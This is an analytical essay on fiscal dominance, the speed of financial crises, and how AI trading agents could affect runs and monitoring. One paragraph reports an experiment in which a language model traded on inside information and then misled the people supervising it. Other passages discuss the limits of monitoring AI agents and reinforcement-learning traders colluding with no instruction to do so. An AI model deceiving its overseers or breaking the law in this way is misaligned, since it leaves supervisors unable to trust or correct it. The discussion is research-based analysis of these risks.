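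The Fed has raised rates regardless. On 16 September, under Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had chosen as chairman, it made its first increase in three years. The vote was unanimous (Mueller, 2026, *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*), so removing Cook beforehand would not have changed the result. Trump backed Warsh the next day and has blamed the wider committee. WSOC-TV's *Trump says Federal Reserve chair Warsh reached out to praise economic growth* reported that by early December investors expected another rise on 9 December, because core inflation, which excludes food and energy, had reached 3.3%. It also reported that Trump told an audience Warsh had phoned him to praise the economy. Powell had rarely spoken to Trump. Warsh is in closer contact with him, but still voted to raise rates when Trump wanted them lower.

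In Japan the pressure has come through appointments. In the summer Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi and her allies called for borrowing costs to stay low while her government tried to put more supporters of low rates on the Bank of Japan's board, according to AsiaOne's *BOJ's slow, dovish revamp casts doubt over long-term rate-hike plans* (2026). The Standard's *Hawkish BOJ policymaker Takata calls for swift hike in rates* reported that both members who voted against September's rate rise were her appointees. They were outvoted on the nine-member board, but a few more appointments could create a majority against raising rates.

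The falling yen then changed the government's mind, at least for a time. A weaker yen makes imported food and fuel more expensive, which voters notice. People familiar with the government's thinking told Reuters that it was unlikely to resist gradual rate rises (*Bank of Japan faces pressure on messaging, rate-hike plans from hawkish Fed*, CNA). The governor, Kazuo Ueda, had all but announced an increase to 1.5% for the meeting ending on 18 December. Japan's finance ministry spent heavily to support the yen against traders who were selling it, but their selling also put the central bank in a stronger position against its own government.

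The ECB has stronger legal protection against fiscal dominance than the Fed or the Bank of Japan. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a candidate for the French presidency, has proposed cancelling the French government debt that the ECB holds. The European Union's treaties forbid the ECB to finance governments, and every member country would have to agree to change them. The Fed and the Bank of Japan are protected by ordinary laws, which their national legislatures could rewrite.

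### What would show that dominance has arrived

How the policy rate responds to inflation is a better test of fiscal dominance than the level of bond yields. If inflation rises by two points and the central bank raises its rate by one, borrowing has become cheaper in real terms. If a central bank keeps doing this while its own forecasts imply a higher rate, and its actual rate falls further below that rate as government debt grows, fiscal dominance is a likely explanation.

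In the autumn of 2026, the Fed's rate was about 3.9%, still above core inflation. Japan's policy rate was 1.25% and its underlying inflation about 2%, so its real rate was negative. A negative real rate is consistent with fiscal dominance, but also with a cautious central bank that does not know what the right rate is. The Bank of Japan's staff estimated that the rate that would neither speed up nor slow the economy was between 1.1% and 2.5%. The bank was also raising rates faster than in the previous two years.

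Large, open-ended bond purchases would be stronger evidence of fiscal dominance if they came while inflation was above target and the bond market was working normally. Emergency purchases with an end date, like the Bank of England's in 2022, would not count unless the end date was repeatedly postponed. Bank of Japan Governor Kazuo Ueda told parliament in November that buying bonds to hold down long-term yields could backfire if investors thought the central bank was financing the government, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

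A dismissal at the Fed would be a serious warning of fiscal dominance, but the votes that followed would be better evidence. Truman replaced two chairmen in three years and still did not get the policy he wanted. The case for fiscal dominance would be much stronger if new governors voted for lower rates while inflation was rising and investors began to expect higher inflation for years ahead.

Fiscal dominance is hardest to detect when the central bank doesn't openly resist the government. In 1947 the Fed's Board left the 2.5% cap in place partly because it expected to lose its freedom if it challenged the cap. It said so in a letter to colleagues, but not in public. Investors saw steady bond prices and a central bank that appeared to agree with its government.

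## How fast crises move and how fast authorities answer

Fiscal dominance can build up for years before the public notices. Traders forced sterling out of the Exchange Rate Mechanism in a working day in 1992, and gilt prices fell for three trading days in 2022 before the Bank of England stepped in. Other crises have done their damage in minutes or hours.

To respond to a crisis, officials must notice the trouble, work out its cause, decide what to do, get any legal approval they need and carry out the decision. Whether they act too late depends on how quickly the damage happens and whether they can undo it afterwards.

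### The share-price crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices had been drifting down that day on news of the Greek debt crisis. At about 2:32 pm an investment firm began selling futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, to protect itself against falling prices. By 2:45 its trading program had sold about 35,000 contracts worth $1.9 billion, according to official findings quoted by Mother Jones (2010). Over the same minutes, longer-term investors, including this firm, sold over 80,000 contracts and bought only about 50,000. Short-term traders had to buy the remaining 30,000 or so, and few wanted to keep them.

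At 2:42 p.m. on May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was 3.9% below the previous day's close. Five minutes later it was down 9.2%. It then took about ninety seconds to regain 543 of the 573 points it had lost in those five minutes. These figures come from testimony in the Senate Banking Committee's *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010).

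Some shares fell much further than the index. Procter & Gamble dropped by about 36%, and shares in one company that had opened above $40 traded at a penny. Many investors leave stop-loss orders with their brokers to sell a share at whatever price is available once it falls to a chosen level. When ordinary buyers withdrew, the only bids left for some shares were stub quotes, token prices that dealers post because a rule requires them to always quote one.

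The first response came from software at 2:45:28, when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused trading in the S&P futures for five seconds. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American futures and share markets, explain in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that the system does this when a trade would set off a chain of stop-loss orders and carry the price outside a preset range. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but nobody could trade (IFM 2011). Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and the futures rose when trading resumed, though the Dow went on falling for more than a minute.

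After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 pm at prices at least 60% away from the last price before 2:40. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities had been made at such prices, according to the CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

Senator Jim Bunning called the cancellations a bailout of careless sellers. The cancellations could also hurt people who had helped stop the fall. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at $10 during the crash and sells them at $38 a few minutes later. If the exchange cancels only her purchase, she has sold 1,000 shares she does not own. If she has to buy them at $40, her profit of $28,000 becomes a loss of $2,000. Terrence Duffy, who chaired the Chicago exchange's parent company, warned the senators about this risk. Traders who expect such losses have less reason to buy in the next crash.

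Explaining the crash took far longer than cancelling the trades. Schapiro and Gensler (2010), in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*, released the final findings on 1 October, 148 days after the crash. Investigators had to reconstruct more than 17 million share trades from one hour, using records that exchanges kept in different forms.

### The Treasury-market swing of 15 October 2014

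American government bond prices swung similarly fast four years later, but they rose before falling. At 8:30 am the government published slightly weak retail sales figures. The yield on ten-year bonds fell by 0.11 percentage points in the next 25 minutes, when past experience suggested a fall of about 0.02. Then, just after 9:33, with no further news, it dropped from 2.02% to 1.86% in six minutes. By 9:45 it was back at 1.99%. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so $100 million of ten-year bonds gained roughly $1.4 million in those six minutes and then lost most of it.

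The U.S. Treasury (2015) and four other agencies published their staff's account 271 days later. The staff found that the amount on offer at posted prices had shrunk to about a fifth of its usual level. Banks that deal in bonds had widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a time some offered almost nothing for sale. Fast trading firms kept the gap narrow but offered smaller quantities. The staff could not trace the drop in yields to a single cause, so if officials had met at 9:39, they would not have known what to fix.

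The main electronic platforms for trading the bonds themselves had no circuit breakers. Trading never stopped and the platforms cancelled no trades, yet the yield recovered. This makes it harder to credit the five-second pause with ending the 2010 crash, since prices might have turned by themselves then too. But the comparison is loose, because bond prices jumped by only about 1.4% before coming back, while the pause in 2010 interrupted a fall that stop-loss orders could have deepened.

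### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Its deposits grew from about $45 billion in 2017 to more than $200 billion in early 2022. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when the Fed raised interest rates. On 8 March 2023 its parent company announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion in new capital.

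The next day customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, almost a quarter of the bank's deposits. On 10 March they requested another $100 billion, which the bank could not pay, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, lost $16.7 billion in deposits over about ten days in September 2008.

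SVB's customers had little reason to wait. Deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 for each depositor at a bank, and about 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured. Suppose a start-up has $10 million in its account and sees a 1% chance that the bank will fail and the start-up will lose a tenth of its uninsured money. Leaving the money there carries an expected loss of $9,750, while moving it takes a few minutes on a phone.

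California's bank regulator closed SVB on the morning of Friday 10 March and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Over the weekend officials looked for a buyer and learned that a second bank, Signature, was in similar trouble. Rappler, a news site, reported that officials were racing to finish before Asian markets opened at about 6 pm on Sunday, Washington time. Shortly after six they announced that they would protect every depositor at both banks. The Fed also created a lending programme for other banks.

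The law accounts for some of that delay. The FDIC must normally choose the method that costs its insurance fund least, which usually means uninsured depositors may lose money. The Treasury secretary can approve an exception after consulting the president, but only if two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's recommend it. This process took about two days, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025). Since 2010 the exception has applied only to banks that have already failed, so officials could not have used it on Thursday to stop the run on SVB.

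Supervisors had lost much more time before the run. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners identified weaknesses in how SVB managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. They planned to downgrade the bank's rating for this risk, but the bank failed before they finished. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, part of its own review, calls the supervision "too deliberative" and says staff kept gathering evidence in search of consensus.

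American regulators must act when a bank's capital falls below set levels. But SVB valued most of its bonds at what it had paid for them, so losses on them did not reduce its reported capital. At the end of 2022 it reported $15.5 billion of capital, while the bonds it intended to hold to maturity had lost about $15 billion in market value. GAO's *Bank Regulation* notes that GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider triggers based on something other than capital. The regulators considered the idea but did not adopt it.

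### Where officials lost the time

| | Share crash, 6 May 2010 | Treasury swing, 15 October 2014 | Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main damage | 5 minutes | 6 minutes | 1 day for the first $42 billion |
| Noticing | Seconds, by software | Prices showed it at once | Examiners saw weaknesses from 2020 |
| Understanding | 148 days | 271 days, with no single cause found | Basic problem clear within hours, full Fed review in seven weeks |
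| Deciding | Hours, to cancel trades | No decision that day | More than two years on supervision, about two days on the rescue |
| Legal approval | None for cancelling trades, weeks for new trading halts | None sought | Board votes on Sunday 12 March |
| Carrying out | After the market closed | Nothing to carry out | Depositors had their money on Monday 13 March |
| Longest part | Understanding | Understanding | Deciding |

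Taking months to understand the two market swings did no direct harm, because prices had already recovered. But in that time nobody could say whether the same thing might happen again the next morning. At SVB, supervisors understood enough to act and had years to do it. A faster committee could have helped there, but in 2014 it still would not have known what to do.

### Trading halts

American exchanges introduced automatic market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. In 2010 the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, so the 9.2% fall did not trigger a halt. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading that afternoon, because the 10% threshold did not apply after 2:30 pm.

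The current rule dates from 2013 and uses the S&P 500. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US stock trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two thresholds apply only until 3:25 pm.

All four halts under this rule in March 2020 came at the 7% threshold.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | Fall in the S&P 500 by the close |
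|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed lower than it had been when trading stopped. The halt on 16 March came one second after the market opened, although the Fed had cut its policy rate almost to zero the evening before. Investors were responding to a pandemic, which a fifteen-minute halt could not change. Share prices reached their low on 23 March, the day the Fed promised to buy government bonds in whatever amount was needed. The halts gave traders time to find cash and check their orders, a more modest aim than stopping a fall.

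A halt can also cause the selling it is meant to prevent. Someone who must raise cash today and sees the market down 6% may sell at once, for fear that trading will stop at 7%. Economists call this the magnet effect. It was especially dangerous under China's rule of January 2016, which stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the main index and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January trading stopped at 9:42 am, resumed at 9:57 and ended for the day about two minutes later. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

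Chinese shares were already falling because of worries about the currency, so the rule does not explain the whole drop. A working group of American exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts of March 2020 had worked as intended, and it found no significant rush to sell before them. This is only weak evidence, because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush to build. The wider gap between the American thresholds is probably better protection. After a first halt in New York, the index has to fall another six percentage points to trigger the next one, compared with two under the Chinese rule.

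Halts on single shares address a different problem, which is trades at prices far from the recent average. After the crash of 2010, the exchanges proposed a five-minute pause in any S&P 500 share that moved by 10% within five minutes. They later replaced this with moving price bands. If a large company's shares have averaged $40 over the past five minutes, the band normally runs from $38 to $42, so no one can sell at a penny. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses.

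These pauses can interfere with one another. An exchange-traded fund holds a collection of shares, and dealers price the fund by adding up the shares' values. On 24 August 2015 the exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 funds and shares. With so many prices missing, dealers could not tell what some funds were worth, and those funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

A halt on one exchange may send orders to another. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling shares so that its dealers could find buyers. Some people told regulators that this sent orders to exchanges where prices were falling faster, while others thought the extra buyers had limited the fall. The Senate Banking Committee heard that the SEC had not settled the question, but the new trading pauses applied to every exchange at once.

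### Standing facilities and deposit insurance

A central bank's standing facility also needs no new decision, because the rate, the eligible borrowers and the acceptable collateral are set in advance. A sound bank that runs short of settlement balances can borrow in minutes, which stops the shortage from turning into a failure, provided that the bank has prepared.

SVB owned plenty of bonds that the Federal Reserve would have accepted as collateral, but it had pledged few of them and could not move the rest to the Fed quickly enough. The Fed found that SVB lacked workable plans for raising cash under stress. Other banks have pledged enough collateral but still hold back from borrowing because they fear looking desperate.

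The fall in bond prices would have limited SVB's borrowing in any case. If a bond that cost $100 is now worth $85, a central bank that lends against market value will lend less than $85. Under its emergency programme of 12 March, the Fed lent the full $100, so banks could pay depositors without selling bonds at a loss. The Treasury put up $25 billion to protect the Fed against losses. A standing facility with those terms might have saved SVB, but every bank would also have known in advance that the Fed would overlook its losses on bonds.

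Fixed lending terms can become too generous when conditions change. By January 2024 a bank could borrow from the emergency programme at about 4.9% and leave the money at the Fed to earn 5.4%. Banks that didn't need cash borrowed anyway to earn the difference, about $5 million a year on each billion dollars. The Fed raised the programme's rate later that month.

Deposit insurance needs even less preparation, because a customer with less than $250,000 in an American bank has no reason to join a run. The amount the FDIC will repay is fixed in advance, and anyone with more than that has a reason to withdraw before others do. Raising the limit would slow runs, but large depositors would then stop checking whether their bank was safe, which is a form of moral hazard. The case for relying partly on depositors to monitor banks looks weak after SVB, where they had shown little concern for years and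 then nearly all left within two days.

### Markets that do not close

In March 2023 officials had from Friday morning to Sunday evening to save SVB's depositors, and most markets closed over the weekend. Even then the pause in trading was incomplete, because people could keep selling USDC, a stablecoin with reserves at SVB. Round-the-clock trading in other markets would remove more of this pause.

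Currencies already trade day and night from Monday morning in Asia to Friday evening in New York, and cryptocurrencies also trade through the weekend. American share exchanges have been moving towards round-the-clock trading too, though not on Saturdays. In November 2024 the SEC approved 24X, a new exchange designed to trade 23 hours each weekday, and in 2025 Nasdaq announced plans for 24-hour weekday trading from the second half of 2026.

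Overnight markets are also thinner. On 5 August 2024, as share prices collapsed in Tokyo, a surge of orders overwhelmed Blue Ocean, the main venue for trading American shares at night, and it stopped trading. Officials designed the market-wide halts for the ordinary trading day, when there are far more buyers.

Payments are closer than share trading to running around the clock. The Fed's FedNow service has let participating banks send instant payments at any hour since July 2023. In November 2025 the Fed raised the limit to $10 million a payment, though banks can set lower limits. Banks in the euro area have had to let customers send instant payments at any hour since October 2025. As of late 2026, Fedwire, which American banks use for their largest payments, still closes at weekends, but the Fed plans to open it on Sundays later in the decade.

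Longer operating hours help the authorities as well as depositors fleeing a bank. A bank that can borrow from the central bank against its bonds on a Sunday may not need rescuing on Monday. The danger arises when customers can withdraw on Saturday night but the central bank cannot lend until Sunday evening. Extending central bank lending hours along with payment hours would close this gap, but people would still have to work out what was happening without a weekend pause.

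### What speed has cost the authorities

Officials acted late in these cases but did not lose control of the financial system. In 2010 and 2014, prices had mostly recovered before officials could have met. In 2023, the authorities were too late to save SVB, but withdrawals from banks outside the largest 25 slowed the following week and stabilised the week after. GAO thinks the guarantee probably helped, but notes that nobody can know what would have happened without it. First Republic, another Californian bank, still lost about $100 billion of deposits and failed on 1 May.

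Acting late worked partly because the authorities could reverse some of the damage. An exchange can cancel a trade after the market closes, and the FDIC can guarantee a deposit after the bank has failed. Britain had no such power on the evening of 16 September 1992, because traders had bought its Deutsche marks in valid transactions that no authority could cancel.

The speed of the run reduced officials' choices. The FDIC usually deals with a failed bank by selling it, but two potential buyers of SVB, PNC and the Royal Bank of Canada, backed away that weekend. A third, First Citizens, bought much of the bank two weeks later. If the run had been slower, the FDIC might have found a buyer before it had to guarantee every deposit. In May 2023 it estimated its loss on SVB at $16.1 billion. The law required it to recover the cost of covering uninsured deposits from other banks, including those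 that had managed their risks better.

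## What trading by AI systems would change

The run on Silicon Valley Bank took two days, with depositors moving money by phone and laptop. An AI system in charge of a firm's cash could react within seconds. In late 2026, however, few financial firms let AI systems move money without a person's approval.

### What AI systems do in finance in late 2026

The best recent evidence for Britain is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of the 196 firms that replied, 86% used AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). About 80% had deployed AI agents, but most of these agents only recommend actions, which a person then approves and carries out. Only 2% of respondents had given agents broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% used or planned to use agents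 to execute trades, start payments or make decisions about customers.

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey, so 2% is about two firms. The ten largest respondents ran 62% of the AI systems that firms considered most important to their business, and a single large bank with autonomous agents could affect markets more than dozens of small ones.

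Survey results elsewhere vary with who was surveyed. Hong Kong's securities regulator questioned 20 large financial groups and their local affiliates, and 30% said they used AI agents, including for some trading-related work (HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*). *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (Zhou, 2026) reports that another Hong Kong study put the share at 13%. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of respondents from the financial sector said they were adopting agents, but more than half of those were still running pilots, according to Reuters' *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026).

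Trading programs that need no human approval have existed for years, but most follow narrow instructions in one market or a few closely related ones. Newer systems can read text, learn from their results and pursue one aim across several markets. *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile*, a 2024 International Monetary Fund article published by CNBC Africa, reports early signs of a change. Exchange-traded funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while ordinary actively managed share funds took more than a year. Since 2017, the direction in which American share prices move in the first 15 seconds after the Fed releases its minutes has also tended to match their direction 15 minutes later. Software that reads the minutes could explain this, though much else about trading has changed since then.

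Official reports from 2026 mostly cover risks other than runs by AI investors, so research on such runs is mostly about a market that does not exist yet. In its October report, the IMF named a fall in the price of AI companies and a major cyberattack among the dangers to markets (The Business Times, *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*). The Bank of England raised similar concerns in its July report (Cyprus Mail, *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets*, 2026). Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, told governments in August that cyber risk from the most advanced AI was the "most immediate concern" (Martin, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, 2026).

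### How AI investors could make a run more likely

Danielsson and Uthemann study such a market by adding AI investors to the run-or-stay game. In this game, the financial system survives if the share of investors who get out is smaller than the system's strength, θ. AI investors in their model can differ from people by estimating θ more accurately, relying on the same information as one another, and getting out faster.

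More accurate estimates change how many investors run, but not how weak the system must be before it fails. Suppose the system fails whenever θ is below 0.4, and each investor's estimate of θ can be wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. If θ is really 0.38, about 60% of investors run and the system fails. If θ is 0.42, about 20% run and it survives. Now suppose AI cuts the largest possible error to 0.01. At 0.38 everybody runs, and at 0.42 nobody does. Crises happen in the same cases as before, but a slight weakening can now take the system from no withdrawals to a complete run, so officials can no longer treat a small number of withdrawals as a warning.

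Whether AI makes runs harder to predict depends on whether it improves the information investors share or what each investor knows privately. Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P Global sell standard data to many firms, and firms often copy the AI methods that have worked best for others. Ten firms that buy the same forecast add only one opinion to the market. If shared information is accurate enough compared with private information, the same system could survive or fail at the same strength, depending on what investors expect of one another. More accurate private estimates, such as those a firm learns from its own customers, have the opposite effect because they give investors less reason to rely on what they share.

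Danielsson and Uthemann represent speed by the chance of getting out in time. The system then fails whenever its strength is below

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ].

As before, c is the cost of staying and b is the payoff from staying if the system survives. μ is the share of investors that are AI systems. A human investor who tries to run gets out with probability p, while an AI investor who tries always gets out. The expression in square brackets is the share of investors who would escape if everyone tried to. An undecided investor thinks the share who escape is equally likely to be anything up to this maximum, so a higher maximum makes a fatal run look more likely.

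If c is half of b and people have a 60% chance of getting out, the threshold in a market without AI is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The table shows how the threshold rises with the number of AI investors, and what happens if people can already get out 95% of the time.

| Share of AI investors, μ | Threshold if p = 0.6 | Threshold if p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.475 |
| Half | 0.40 | 0.488 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |

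When p is 0.6, a system with a strength of 0.35 survives if all its investors are people and fails if half of them are AI systems. When p is 0.95, AI makes hardly any difference. The formula has no variable for time, and giving people faster phones would raise the threshold just as AI does. This suggests that AI would make the most difference among investors who are still slow, such as companies that keep large deposits at one bank, and the least in markets where fast trading programs already dominate.

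The model leaves out a great deal. Each investor makes a single choice, and AI and human investors face the same costs and rewards. It has no central bank, although Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI investors would be less likely to run if they expected a well-prepared central bank to step in. The model supports the claim that faster exits make a system more fragile, but it cannot show by how much, because they have not used data to choose the values of μ, p, c and b.

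They also expect AI to make markets calmer on ordinary days. If AI investors conclude that a shock is harmless, they buy what others are selling and prices recover quickly, but if they conclude that it is dangerous, they all sell. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, warn that officials who see low volatility on ordinary days might decide that AI had made markets safer. The warning is plausible but hard to test, because years of calm would fit both this theory and AI having made markets safer.

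*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) estimates that AI makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger, based on 99.5 million holdings that American investment managers reported between 2013 and 2024. In support, it reports that returns among the managers it classifies as AI-driven differed about as much in stressful periods as in calm ones. Meng and Chen would expect this if AI systems made the same mistakes in both. But the data are quarterly and cover few crises. The estimate also assumes that about 70% of institutions have adopted AI, a figure Meng and Chen infer from how similar managers' holdings have become. Holdings can converge for other reasons, including the growth of index funds. The paper also uses one symbol for both market depth and its inverse, which makes it hard to check whether AI deepens the market or thins it.

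### When many agents use the same model

Banks usually protect themselves against error by spreading their risks. Suppose a bank runs 1,000 AI agents, and each has a 1% chance of losing £1 million in a year. If their mistakes are independent, the bank should expect to lose about £10 million a year and will very rarely lose more than £20 million. If all the agents run on the same model and a fault in that model causes the losses, the bank has a 99% chance of losing nothing in a year and a 1% chance of losing £1 billion. The average loss is the same in both cases. Dividing the work among 10,000 smaller agents makes the independent case safer, but it doesn't reduce the loss from a shared fault.

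Nagaraj and Lee develop this point mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). Both work in the Federal Reserve System, though the views are their own. They show that when agents share a foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which developers build other products), adding more agents cannot reduce the average loss in the worst cases below a certain level. Separating agents into groups can stop a fault from spreading between groups, but it does not help if all the groups have the fault from the start.

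Nagaraj and Lee are also doubtful about monitoring. When harm is reversible, officials or software can detect a mistake and correct it. But Nagaraj and Lee prove that the chance of an irreversible disaster is the same under every monitoring policy. Suppose a group of agents has a 2% chance each year of doing something that nobody can undo. Over ten years the chance is about 18%, however closely people watch. Only changes made beforehand can reduce it, such as removing the agents' ability to take that action or reducing the number of firms that depend on the same model.

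The proof depends heavily on the assumption that no review can intercept the irreversible action before it takes effect. This holds for some cryptocurrency transfers, but not for a payment that a bank holds for an hour or a trade that an exchange can cancel in the evening. The argument is therefore strongest as advice about design. If a regulator forces large payments by AI agents to wait, people can review them before they become irreversible. Nagaraj and Lee call all their numbers illustrative and say that fitting the theory to real data is the main problem they leave open.

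Financial firms already depend on a few suppliers. In the British survey, the three largest providers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of firms' relationships with such providers, and only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving their cloud provider. These figures count contracts and do not measure how much trading would stop or go wrong if one model failed.

Firms may choose the same model because it makes fewer mistakes, so a rule requiring a wider range of models could push some of them towards worse ones. Such a rule would reduce the risk of a rare shared failure but cause more frequent small losses. It might not even reduce that risk by much. Members of an expert group convened by the Bank of England and the FCA observed that fast, autonomous systems can fail together even if their models differ, because attackers can reach them through the same weak points (AI Consortium's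 *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026)).

### What AI traders have done in experiments

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested language models for herding. Lee also co-wrote the paper on shared models. Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment that the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with financial professionals. Participants trade one after another in an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the earlier trades and gets a private hint about the asset's value that is right 70% of the time. A trader herds when she ignores her own hint and copies the others.

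In the basic version of the game, copying is a mistake, because the price already reflects what earlier traders knew. Suppose the first two traders get good hints and buy, which raises the price from 50 to about 84. If the third trader gets a bad hint, it cancels out one of the good ones, and her best estimate of the asset's value is about 70. That is below the price, so she should sell even though both earlier traders bought.

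Hansen and Lee found that language models followed their own hints more often than the professionals had, and so herded less. This is evidence against the common assumption that AI traders would copy one another. But when explicitly instructed to maximise profit, the models did herd in versions of the game where herding was profitable. They also showed some human biases, presumably learned from human-written text.

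The result offers limited reassurance about shared models because the experiment gave each trader a separate hint. Ten copies of one model reading the same news might all sell at once without any of them copying another. An experiment by Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues (2025) also suggests that language models may trade alike. It put them into a laboratory market in which human traders often create a bubble. The models kept prices close to the asset's true value, but their strategies varied less than people's do, which helps when the common strategy is right.

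Runs differ from herding because an investor may be right to leave simply because others are leaving. In *Bank Run, Interrupted* (2023), Sophia Kazinnik had ChatGPT play bank customers deciding whether to withdraw their deposits, to study how people might behave. Iñaki Aldasoro and Ajit Desai tested a language model as a bank's cash manager for the BIS, in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025). Without special training, it kept cash in reserve for unexpected needs and put urgent payments first, much as a careful human manager would. This is sensible for one bank, but if every bank's system held back payments during a scare, each would be waiting for money from the others. The experiment tested one agent at a time, so it cannot show whether the banks would get stuck.

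Trading programs can also learn to cooperate at everyone else's expense. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, describes a simulated market in which several well-informed traders were programs that used reinforcement learning. Such a program tries different actions and repeats those that have earned the most. The programs could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which kept their profits high.

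The programs learned to hold back in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, a program could tell from the price that a rival had traded too aggressively, and it responded by trading aggressively itself. The threat of lower profits deterred all of them from doing so. When prices were noisy, no such threat was possible, but the programs still held back because of a flaw in how they learned. An aggressive trade that makes money on average will sometimes lose badly by chance. A program that suffers such a loss may record the trade as a poor choice and rarely try it again. If all the programs learn this way, they all become too cautious.

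Prices carried less information under both mechanisms, which would be a problem for a central bank that works through market prices and uses them to learn about the economy. Competition law would also be hard to apply, since it usually depends on finding an agreement, and here there is none. But the programs were far simpler than current language models, and they learned over a very large number of rounds in an unchanging market. Real markets may change before traders can settle into such a pattern.

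In another experiment, cited by Danielsson and Uthemann, Scheurer and colleagues told a language model to make profits while obeying securities law. When the model received inside information, it traded illegally and then misled the people supervising it. One simulated case cannot show how common such behavior would be, but it matters for any proposal that relies on firms' AI systems to report truthfully to a regulator.

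### Giving the authorities AI systems of their own

Central banks already use AI, mainly to help their staff analyse information. The BIS bulletin *Artificial intelligence in central banking* (2024) describes its use in statistics, forecasting, banking supervision and the oversight of payments. The European Central Bank's supervisors, for example, use a tool called Athena to search documents about banks.

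Danielsson and Uthemann want the authorities to go much further. They propose that central banks and regulators acquire AI systems that can analyse the whole financial system, probably by hiring private companies, and connect these AI systems directly to the ones that firms use. The authority's system could then query the firms' systems about what each firm would do in a given situation, add up the answers, calculate how prices would respond and repeat the query.

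Suppose officials ask firms' AI systems how they would trade if bond yields rose by one percentage point, and the answers imply sales that would push yields up by another 0.3 points. Officials then ask about that further rise, and the answers imply sales that would add 0.09 points. If the rounds continue this way, the total rise settles at about 1.4 points. If each round instead added 0.9 times as much as the one before, the total would reach ten points, and officials would have found a dangerous spiral before it happened. The Bank of England has run this type of exercise with people at financial firms, but it had only two rounds and took a lot of their time.

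The proposal also includes automatic support. Once market prices or other indicators crossed a preset line, banks would receive cash or securities from the central bank against collateral, without waiting for a committee. Important firms other than banks might also be eligible. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that this could prevent a run as well as stop one. If investors know the central bank will not let a price fall below 90, a strategy that pays off only at 80 is no longer worth trying. A more ambitious version would let the authority's AI system test several responses through its links with firms and then carry out the best one, alone or with a person watching.

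### Gaming, false alarms and moral hazard

Firms would have reasons to mislead a regulator's AI system. A bank whose system reports that it would sell everything in a crisis may face stricter rules, so the bank benefits from a milder answer. Regulators could compare answers with what firms later did, which would work well for everyday behaviour but not for crises, because they are rare. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) cites data showing that a typical rich country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43. Firms also change their behaviour once they know what a regulator is measuring, so a firm's accurate answers in calm years may be weak evidence of how it would act in the next crisis.

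Crises are also so rare that even a very accurate warning system would raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a system checks the market on each of 250 trading days a year, detects every real crisis, and wrongly reports one on only 0.1% of ordinary days. Over 43 years, it would raise about eleven false alarms for every real one. The false alarms would hardly matter if an alarm only triggered an offer of one-day loans to banks against good collateral, but they could be very expensive if it committed the central bank to buying bonds.

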